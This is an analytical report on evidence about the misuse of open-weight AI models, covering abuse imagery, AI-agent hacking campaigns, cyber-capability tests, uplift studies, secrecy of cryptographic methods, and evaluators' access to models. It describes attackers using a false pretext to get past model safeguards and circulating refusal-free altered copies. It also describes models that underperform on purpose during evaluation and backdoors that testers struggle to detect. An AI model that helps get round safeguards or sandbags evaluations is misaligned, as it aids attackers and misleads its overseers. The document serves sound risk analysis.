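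People have also made and shared altered models for this purpose. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 of them on a single dark-web forum. Some produced likenesses of identified victims, who continue to be harmed long after the original abuse has ended.

The evidence linking released weights to this harm comes from what analysts see offenders doing and saying, not from a count of which model produced each image. The IWF has also found AI-generated abuse images on hosted chatbot services on the ordinary web, and a single app can now produce such images with little effort. Keeping weights private would not have prevented all of this harm, but it would have denied offenders the tools they prefer.

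### Attacks on computer systems

The evidence on hacking is less clear. In August 2026 Dream, an Israeli security company, published an account of an attack on an Asian government by a team of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of actions. The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan. Dream had found an online archive of 1,395 files from the operation. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents worked for about four days, with up to eight running at once. They compromised 85 government accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. They also scanned for weaknesses in other organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

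Taiwan's government confirmed part of this account. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs detected attacks on government agencies in July, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). The ministry said the attacks came from overseas and combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw, and that the agencies had dealt with them. Its statement did not mention China.

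How much the agents did alone is uncertain. Cris Thomas, of the security company Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter that "there's still a human in there somewhere", since someone had to choose the target and set the objective. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous". The company says in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* that building a system this effective takes much more work than running a model. The agents exploited familiar weaknesses, such as predictable passwords, rather than previously unknown software flaws.

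#### Whether the attackers used open weights

News reports attributed the attack to open-source AI, a phrase that can refer to language models or to agent software. Dream named Hermes and OpenClaw, which are open-source agent software. They organise the work and pass instructions to a language model, which can be open or closed. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) mentions eight open-source models, apparently confusing models with agents. It also quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who notes that Dream's report does not identify the model.

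Lagonsin reports Dream as saying that the attackers used "public AI models", which could mean models with public weights or hosted models open to any customer. The attackers used a false pretext to get past the models' safeguards, which they would not have needed to do if someone had already removed the models' refusals. This is weak evidence that the models were hosted, or at least unaltered.

Hogue-Spears also found a contradiction in Dream's report. The summary says the attackers installed backdoors, or hidden ways to get back in, but the detailed account says a login check stopped one such attempt. Dream sells security services to governments, so it benefits from alarm about such attacks. The ministry's statement makes it hard to dismiss the whole story, but the attack isn't good evidence about the effect of public weights.

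#### An attacker who used a hosted open model

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had better information about another attacker, a Chinese speaker who used Hermes with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the attacker sent requests to DeepSeek's hosted service instead of running a downloaded copy. The company could in principle have seen those requests and closed the account.

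The AI found targets, looked up known flaws and tried to exploit them without further instructions, but none of these attempts succeeded. The attacker did more damage manually, including stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 still thinks the AI came close, because only the targets' configuration stopped it.

The attacker had also tried American models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests, and that it had already disabled an account linked to the campaign when the researchers made contact. Unit 42 suspects that the attacker turned to DeepSeek because of such controls. If so, the important difference was how strictly each host policed its service. An open-weight model with a strict host would have been no more useful to this attacker than a closed one, unless they had downloaded it.

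Closed models have also been involved in attacks. In 2025 Anthropic reported stopping a largely autonomous espionage campaign that had used Claude. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI's models, whose weights were private.

#### Forum talk and altered copies

Some attackers are interested in open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, published about a week after Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round the model's safeguards. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said criminals who had previously bought purpose-built fraud tools from other criminals could use the model to build their own.

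Forum posts are evidence of what people intend to do. In June, before the summer's stronger open models came out, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-written malware found in real use was still poor, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

Within days of Z.AI publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, people were offering altered copies that they described as free of refusals. One listing was dated 29 August. Research on refusal training had made this predictable. The uploaders' descriptions are weak evidence of how well the copies work. The copies show that a safeguard failed, but nobody seems to have publicly linked one to an attack, and it is unknown whether anyone was harmed as a result.

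### How capable open models are at hacking

The US and UK governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in July 2026, just before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of two tests. On ExploitBench, the models worked on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The other test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI had already used to test GLM-5.2.

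| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The difference is large, and the first row is the best evidence that open models were well short of the most dangerous abilities in July. It doesn't rule out that Kimi K3 could sometimes achieve code execution, because a model that succeeded on 7% of such tasks would have about a one-in-20 chance of failing all 41.

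The one complete network attack is more worrying. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems without human help, once someone had told it to and given it a way in. The simulation is easier than a real network because it has no defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers built in a route to the goal.

The comparison with closed models is also limited because the institutes had switched off those models' safeguards for ordinary customers. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. A criminal without special access may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable model that refuses.

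The July result soon went out of date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that GLM-5.3 more than doubled the result of GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, on ExploitBench's overall score, which gives credit for partial progress. The GLM-5.3 score comes from Z.AI, whose figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match the institutes'. That is some reason to trust its figure for the new model, though it may have copied the matching figures from the institutes.

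#### The lag behind closed models

One way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to find the closed model that an open one matches and compare their release dates. The American institute CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The four-month lag in hacking agrees with AISI's estimate of four to seven months. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier put the general lag at six months to a year, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

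The gap between open and closed models varied by task, which the single figure doesn't show. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well on AISI's short tasks as a closed model from five months earlier, but in the long simulated attack it did worse than a weaker closed model from seven months earlier. Long attacks require planning and persistence as well as knowledge of hacking, and AISI could not tell which of these the open models lacked. AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it had more of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

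Open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Extra attempts are little use if the model fails at the same step every time, but they help when success is partly luck or when there are many possible victims.

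A lag measured on past models is an unreliable basis for a forecast. AISI observed unusually large improvements in two closed models in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open models would make the same jump. GLM-5.3's August score suggests that open developers are catching up quickly, although they had not yet caught up. If the lag stays at a few months, criminals will be able to download models next year that are much stronger than those behind most of the harms recorded so far. The short and fairly mild record of hacking with open-weight models is therefore only limited reassurance.

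### Biological and chemical weapons

Tests and forecasts exist for biology and chemistry, but public evidence of an attack made possible by an open model is lacking. The tests mostly measure knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of the estimated human expert score on one set of questions about practical laboratory problems. A person with an expert's answers still has to obtain materials, do the physical work and avoid getting caught.

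Uplift studies try to measure how much a model improves what people can do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model on its own, and people working with the model. Comparing the last two shows whether people contribute anything beyond passing on the model's answers.

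Uplift is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. If 10% of participants complete a task with a search engine and 30% complete it with the model, the uplift is 3. If nobody succeeds without the model but someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability.

The ratio can mislead on its own. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% gives an uplift of 5, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives only 2, although it adds ten times as many successes. An infinite ratio may mean only that the study was too small to include the rare person who would have succeeded without help.

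Small samples are a common problem. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found too few participants, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. Suppose two of 20 people succeed without a model and five of 20 succeed with it. The uplift is 2.5-fold, but that difference could easily be chance. A company could truthfully report no statistically significant effect from a model that more than doubles people's chances. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift. They also want companies that claim a model is safe to show that any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance.

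Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks. Success at a substitute may be a poor predictor of success at making a weapon. The existing studies therefore don't support a confident claim about whether models help would-be attackers a great deal.

Even a perfect study comparing people who have a model with people who have a search engine would measure what AI adds, not what open weights add. To measure the effect of open weights, researchers would have to give the comparison group the hosted models that anyone can already use, with their safeguards on. The difference might be small if hosted models are easy to trick, or large if their safeguards work well.

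#### What a clean record is worth

The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that open weights are safe, because the forecasts concern rare disasters. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 extra deaths a year comes mostly from a small added chance of a very deadly pandemic. If that chance were a third of a percentage point a year, there would still be about a 99% chance of no such pandemic in the first three years, so the record so far is almost as likely if Greenblatt is right as it is if the risk is zero.

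The same record is some evidence against more alarming forecasts. Several years without a major biological attack would be a good reason to doubt a forecast that open models would cause one every year or two. But the relevant period has been short, because models that might significantly help an attacker have existed only since about 2025, and open versions followed later.

Testing may not settle the matter either. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, telling Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The paper also notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, GLM-5.2 matched that model at hacking. AISI warns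 against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, so GLM-5.2 may not match Opus 4.6 in biology. But GLM-5.2's safeguards are weaker, and CAISI found that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

### Why attribution is hard

A company that hosts a model has a record of a criminal's requests, which it can connect to an account and pass to the police. If the criminal runs downloaded weights instead, any record stays on the criminal's own computer. Travis Lanham, of the security company Armadin, told Axios that an attacker with a local copy can "operate with zero visibility to any provider or defender".

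Differences in detection distort the public record of misuse. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with downloaded ones. Hosts detect and report 40 of the first group, while investigators happen to discover five of the second. Based on published cases, hosted models would seem eight times as dangerous, although the two are equally so. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can correct the count.

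Unit 42 found out about the attacker in the DeepSeek case by accident. The attacker's AI agent had started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the attacker's tools, targets and session logs. Dream also relied on files it found online. Careful attackers make fewer such mistakes, so we may learn little about the most skilled ones from the known cases.

Abuse imagery is easier to document because it is illegal and offenders circulate it. The IWF can count the images without knowing who made them. Some files contain details of the software that produced them, though these are often missing. Fraudulent emails and malware usually contain no such clue, since text from an open model can look the same as text from a closed one or from a person. IWF analysts still think they see only part of the imagery problem, because offenders keep models on offline devices and exchange them through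 encrypted networks.

Identifying the model would not establish what the attacker would have done without it. An attacker who used GLM-5.2 might otherwise have tricked a hosted model, bought a stolen account, done the work by hand or given up. Investigators can sometimes find evidence of this, such as the offenders' warnings against hosted services and the refused requests to OpenAI. Without such evidence, a confirmed attack with an open model shows that the model was useful to the attacker, but not how much harm publishing the model added.

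For these reasons, the number of known cases probably understates the misuse of downloaded weights, but it cannot be used to estimate by how much. Hogue-Spears suggests that anyone reading about an AI attack should first ask which model ran it. Investigators might be able to identify the model more often from attackers' seized computers than from network logs, because a downloaded model would still be on the disk.

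## Whether a withheld method stays secret

A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers have to know a method to use it, and they carry that knowledge to conferences and to their next employer. Companies still try to keep methods private, for commercial reasons as well as safety. Whether this helps depends on how long the secret lasts and what defenders do in the meantime.

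### How methods leak

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, studied how companies could protect their methods. They define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. This includes better ways to train a model, refine it afterwards, run it cheaply or get better answers from it, but excludes general knowledge that is already public.

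Some of these methods take tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a few sentences. The RAND team found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to protect. Experts at its workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Companies can also reveal a method by selling a product that uses it. Outsiders could easily see, for example, that some new models reasoned at length before answering. Publishing a model's weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make it.

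Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal or leak a method. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to methods, including getting a researcher to reveal details in conversation, learning from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about people, especially employees who accidentally say too much. They also thought that even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords. These are expert judgements, and nobody knows how often each kind of leak happens.

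The RAND framework has five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Installs basic monitoring on important devices |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Shares sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or a dishonest employee | Divides research into formal compartments, bans personal devices |
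| 4 | A state agency with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Encrypts compartments separately, restricts staff travel |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Uses isolated buildings, bans remote work, may house staff on site |

The main protection is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that no single person can give away all of it. This is awkward for AI research because people often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed on the first two levels, which resemble ordinary good practice, but disagreed about whether the benefits of the higher ones justify the lost productivity. A company might need a government's help to reach the top levels. Yet a state would have good reason to spend $10 million on a theft, since developing a leading model costs far more.

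Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately take no position on which methods deserve protection. They say the decision should depend on how much harm a method could enable, how likely others are to discover it, and competition between developers. That is reasonable for a security guide, but it leaves the hardest judgement to companies with a commercial interest in secrecy. A company could use the same framework to keep secret a dangerous technique or one that would make everyone's models safer.

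### What a secret is worth in months

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls each year by a factor of 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or about 2.8, which they round to three.

At this rate, a secret method that cuts the computing needed by a factor of *k* is worth roughly 8 × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) months of average progress. A 10% saving is worth about five weeks, a halving is worth eight months, and a tenfold saving is worth about 27 months.

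A rival may need less time than this to reach the secret-holder's current level, because it can also spend more. The computing power used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Together with better methods, that growth gives a roughly 14-fold annual gain, enough to make up a tenfold disadvantage in a little over ten months. The secret-holder would have advanced further by then, but the rival would have the capability the secrecy was meant to delay. If the rival steals the method or works it out, the lead from that method ends at once.

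The eight-month figure is an average from a period when researchers published many of their best ideas. Progress could be slower if everyone kept secrets, or faster now that AI helps with the research.

### Google's withheld quantum circuits

The best-documented recent attempt to withhold a method comes from quantum computing. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. Each user has a public key that anyone can see and a private key that ordinary computers can't feasibly work out from it. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could, but nobody has built one large enough.

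In March 2026 a team at Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of quantum memory, could find a cryptocurrency private key in about nine minutes (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). Earlier estimates called for nearly 20 times as many qubits. The team did not publish its circuits, the exact sequence of operations the computer would perform.

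One member, Craig Gidney, had found the main improvement about a year before he described the episode in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He had published similar work and planned to publish this too, but others objected that it might help attackers more than defenders. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that someone would build a capable machine within years. Some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time.

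Babbush and colleagues also argued against staying silent, because people who overestimate how hard an attack is may put off upgrading. But they warned that unsupported claims could cause panic among cryptocurrency owners. They settled on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone has a valid solution without revealing it. Google discussed the work with the US government before publishing. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to do the same.

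#### What the proof established

The proof concerned one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. The attack repeats this step many times, and the repetitions account for most of its computation. Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit, tests it on 9,024 random inputs and checks that its size is within stated limits. The proof shows that Google ran this program on a circuit that passed, without revealing the circuit.

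Size here means the number of logical qubits and the number of Toffoli gates. Each logical qubit is error-corrected and made from many physical qubits. Toffoli gates are the resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time.

| | Circuit with fewer qubits | Circuit with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Proved limit for one addition | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million gates |
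| Claimed limit for the whole attack | 1,200 qubits, 90 million gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million gates |

André Schrottenloher's *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) gives the arithmetic for deriving the second row from the first. The attack needs 28 additions, each with about 197,000 extra gates to look up a value, and 16 extra qubits overall. With the first circuit, each addition takes about 2.9 million gates including the lookup, so the attack needs about 81 million gates and 1,191 qubits. With the second, it needs about 64 million gates and 1,441 qubits.

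A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would have only about a one-in-8,000 chance of passing all 9,024 random tests. Rarer errors could go undetected, but the attack tolerates them. The proof didn't cover the estimates of half a million physical qubits and nine minutes, which depend on assumptions about future hardware.

#### Flaws in the proof's code

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. The proof was for a circuit that supposedly used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that Google's original checking program accepted the forgery because of flaws in its code. The circuit really had about six million Toffoli gates and broke a basic rule of quantum computing, so it would not have worked on a real machine.

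Google fixed the flaws, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But for two weeks, nobody could have told a real proof from a forged one by checking it. Readers of a zero-knowledge proof can't look for mistakes in the method itself, as they could in an ordinary paper, so they have to trust the software that checks the method. Trail of Bits found the flaws only because Google had published that software with good instructions.

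#### How others matched the circuits

On 1 June, about two months after Google's announcement, Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, on matching the secret circuits. Schrottenloher's versions needed about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5–10% fewer Toffoli gates. Like earlier researchers in the field, he published the design and the code so that others could reproduce the result. He declined to discuss Google's arguments for secrecy at length.

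Google's own earlier work had given him the main idea. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*, which the team had published in October 2025, described a more compact way to do a key calculation in a different quantum algorithm, and the elliptic-curve attack needs a similar calculation. Gidney wrote that the team had known all along that anyone who read its papers could "put two and two together", and hadn't expected the secret to last the year.

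Gidney now thinks researchers "should just publish openly", for three reasons. Announcing a secret attracts attention, and in a field as small as quantum computing it could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. People also find a solution more easily when they know one exists. He gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Finally, criminals or hostile governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the answer, which would be a serious danger if capable quantum computers already existed.

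His first reason soon gained support. Gidney said Google's paper had directly prompted a public contest to design better circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people and their AI agents took part, and that each could build on the others' published work. The contest scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates. Google's better circuit scored 2.99 billion, and by 26 July the contestants had lowered the score to 1.50 billion. Justin Drake co-authored both Google's paper and *ECDSA.Fail*.

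The comparison somewhat favors the contestants, because their task was easier and they checked their circuits only on limited sets of inputs. A version adapted to the real attack still had fewer qubits and gates than Google's. Long and colleagues stress that they have not built a complete attack or estimated the resources it would need.

Gidney's second reason is harder to test, because Schrottenloher had the earlier papers as well as the announcement. But Google's figures helped outsiders narrow the search. Trail of Bits compared the announced number of qubits with older designs and identified roughly 512 qubits of overhead that Google must have avoided. The timing is also consistent with Gidney's reason. His improvement stayed private for most of a year before the announcement, and nobody published an equivalent in that time. After the announcement, it stayed private for only two months.

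Gidney co-authored the withheld work, so his criticism of the approach carries more weight than an outsider's would. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, a blog post from the week of the announcement, Aaronson had already doubted that secrecy would help much once other groups knew a smaller circuit existed. The withholding had at first reminded him of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 worked out how much uranium a chain reaction needed but didn't publish the answer. The security experts he most respected rejected the comparison. They told him that long experience favoured publishing and that owners of vulnerable systems might need a fright.

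### Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and AES

Four months after Google's announcement, Anthropic published in full its methods for two attacks on cryptography. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found the attacks for about $100,000 each.

One was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. Claude found a previously unknown symmetry in the scheme's mathematics in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert in the field. The expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports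 that the attack recovered a key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on one large server.

The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how strong the full cipher is. Claude sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It also consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published both papers, code that demonstrates the HAWK attack, and a record of Claude's reasoning about AES. The HAWK result went to the public NIST mailing list at the same time.

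Anthropic judged publication safe because neither attack threatened a system in use. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger versions remained impractical to break. The AES attack doesn't work on the full cipher. Even against a seven-round version, the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, which would take over a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

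Publishing the attack on HAWK had a clear benefit, since the competition was meant to find weaknesses before anyone relied on a scheme. Keeping the attack secret would have left a weak scheme in the competition. HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme soon after publication, according to *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*, an article on a French site for software developers.

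### When secrecy buys useful time

Secrecy is most useful when defenders can fix the problem before someone else finds the method. HAWK's designers had between four and eight weeks' notice, and the remedy was not to adopt the scheme. But replacing elliptic-curve cryptography takes years. Google's target for moving to safer methods is 2029, at least 33 months after its announcement, so two months of secrecy covered at most about 6% of that time. Long and colleagues cite a NIST draft that would let some uses of the older cryptography continue until 2035.

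Like Thinking Machines, Google compared its approach to the way security researchers disclose software flaws. Trail of Bits points out that those researchers also eventually publish the details, usually 30 days after a fix is available, because defenders need them too. A zero-knowledge proof can give people a reason to upgrade, but it doesn't show them how the attack works. Google also had no date by which everyone would be safe, so it might have had to keep the circuits secret for a decade.

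A secret is unlikely to last if earlier papers already contain most of it. Gidney calls secrets "contagious", because keeping one may require keeping others. To protect its circuits properly, Google would have had to hold back the October paper, which was mainly about another use of quantum computers. An AI company may also have to withhold a lot of harmless research to protect one dangerous idea. A new method is hard to keep secret if it extends something the company's researchers have already published or taught to people who now work elsewhere.

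The announcement can also guide rivals, which makes it an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five groups are working on a problem and each has a 2% chance of solving it in any month. The first success then takes about ten months on average. If an announcement raises the number of groups to 50, the average falls to less than two months, even if the announcement doesn't improve any group's chance of solving the problem.

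A vaguer announcement would help rivals less but also be less convincing. Google published exact figures and a proof because it expected sceptical cryptocurrency owners to dismiss anything less. A private warning avoids this trade-off when a few people can make the repair, as with HAWK. It wouldn't have worked for Bitcoin, which has no central owner and can change its cryptography only if a large community agrees.

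An AI company with a better training method doesn't need to announce it. Keeping quiet removes one source of hints about the method, although the company's products may still provide others. But nobody can patch a cheaper training method as they would a software flaw, so the delay before others learn the method mostly benefits the company's shareholders, unless someone uses that time to improve security or prepare for the next models.

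### How AI shortens the window

A rival may be able to pay for AI to independently discover a withheld method in a few days, work that used to take a specialist months or years. Claude found the HAWK attack for about $100,000, directed by someone with no special knowledge of that kind of cryptography. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos Preview gave some protection at the time, but that protection weakens as open-weight models catch up.

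The AES work also suggests how an announcement could help an AI system find a withheld method. At first Claude made no serious attempt at the problem, treating the existing attacks as impossible to improve. It changed its approach after a researcher wrote that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need encouragement. Proof that a better method exists would be a stronger reason to keep looking than encouragement, and would help people decide where to spend $100,000.

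AI's contribution to the elliptic-curve contest is less clear. Long and colleagues classified 400 accepted changes to the circuits and found that 61% mainly removed unnecessary work, a repetitive kind of improvement that AI agents do well. People supplied many of the connections to earlier research. The contest had no comparison group working without AI, so its results don't measure how much the agents sped up the work.

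Withheld solutions seem easiest to rediscover when a program can test them automatically. The contestants' agents could try an idea, have a program score it and immediately try another. To produce its proof, Google had to define success precisely enough for a program to check, and an AI agent needs the same kind of definition to search for a solution. A new way of training large models is harder to test because a convincing trial may take a lot of computing. Such a method may stay secret longer, unless small trials turn out to be good enough.

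Checking can also slow discovery. Claude took about a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. A rival would face the same delay unless it could try the attack on a real target, as with HAWK.

AI tools also create new ways for secrets to leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's files could reveal a method to employees who aren't supposed to know it. A company that wants AI to speed up its research has to give it access to that research, which makes compartmentalisation harder.

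Anthropic left open what researchers should do if an AI finds a practical attack on cryptography that people already rely on. By December the question had become more pressing. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of the standards meant to replace elliptic-curve cryptography. The attack is far from practical, and the standards remain secure against it. On 3 December NIST (2026) issued a statement on recent cryptographic research. Johnson's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026) reports that the agency stood by its new standards but was considering retiring the older cryptography sooner.

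If an AI found a practical attack on a widely used standard, publishing the method would put everyone who relied on the standard at risk, and replacing it would take years. Whoever found the attack would have to warn enough people to start the replacement, but the warning might lead others to discover the same attack within weeks.

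## Showing evaluators and regulators what the public cannot see

When a developer withholds model weights, methods and test details, the public can't check its safety claims. Restricted disclosure is a partial substitute, in which an evaluator or regulator examines the evidence and publishes a conclusion.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for working this way. Some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of how the company trains its models. Withholding commercially sensitive information mainly protects the company rather than the public. Readers usually can't tell which reason applies to a redacted passage.

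### What evaluators receive

Charnock and colleagues divide what a company can give an evaluator into access to the model, information about it, and time. They sort the information into four kinds, and a company can disclose each kind more or less fully.

| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and websites the company left out | How much of the data is dual-use, and how much slipped past the filters | A detailed breakdown, plus controlled searches of the data |
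| Deployment | The model's standing instructions and the tools it can use | Private settings for those tools | The design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| The company's own tests | Brief statements about the results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list | Filter settings and measured performance | Direct access to the filters and the data behind refusal training |

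The minimum disclosure can reveal very little. OpenAI once assured METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR learned that OpenAI knew of no conflict, but not how thoroughly OpenAI had looked for one. For the worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods rather than repeat its tests. That makes sense for experiments few outsiders could afford to run, though the reviewers still depend on the company's results.

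Deeper access to the model lets testers find things that ordinary questioning misses. If a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who collects 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the tester can read the probability the model assigns to each next word and calculate how likely that reply is without waiting for it to appear. White-box access also lets the tester examine and alter the model's internal calculations, which can expose dangerous abilities that questioning would not reveal.

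One kind of access can't fully replace another. For example, Charnock and colleagues say a black-box tester would find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, even with the full training data. Evaluators also need time to use extra access, and companies have often given them very little. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue aims of their own, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

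In a week, evaluators can mostly run only tests they already have. They can't design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons, which limits how reassuring a clean result can be. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a serious hidden problem, and the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result from a hurried test that would catch the problem a quarter of the time lowers that chance to 16%, while one from a thorough test that would catch it three-quarters of the time lowers it to 6%. A press release could describe both results as "external testing found no serious problem".

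Longer tests can also delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model during testing, so that the version it sells differs from the one the evaluators tested. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest matching access to the stakes. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access with comprehensive information would suit a model with a large jump in ability. They think these levels correspond to the code's different standards of "appropriate" access, which the code leaves vague.

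### Testing a model that doesn't refuse

When a model gives a poor answer to a dangerous question, an evaluator has to work out whether it was unable to help or declined to. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on OpenAI's biology questions because it refused to answer, not because it lacked the knowledge. Evaluators therefore ask the company for a helpful-only model with the filters around it switched off.

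A helpful-only model can mislead evaluators and regulators if it still refuses some requests. If it gets 49 of 100 questions right, gets 21 wrong and refuses 30, it scores 49%. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 49% to 79%. A company that reported only the 49% could make the model look safe when it wasn't.

The model might also answer badly on purpose, or the extra training might have damaged some of its skills. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting evaluators read the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell a hidden refusal from a real lack of ability. Fine-tuning is another check, because an ability that appears after a little training was probably there already.

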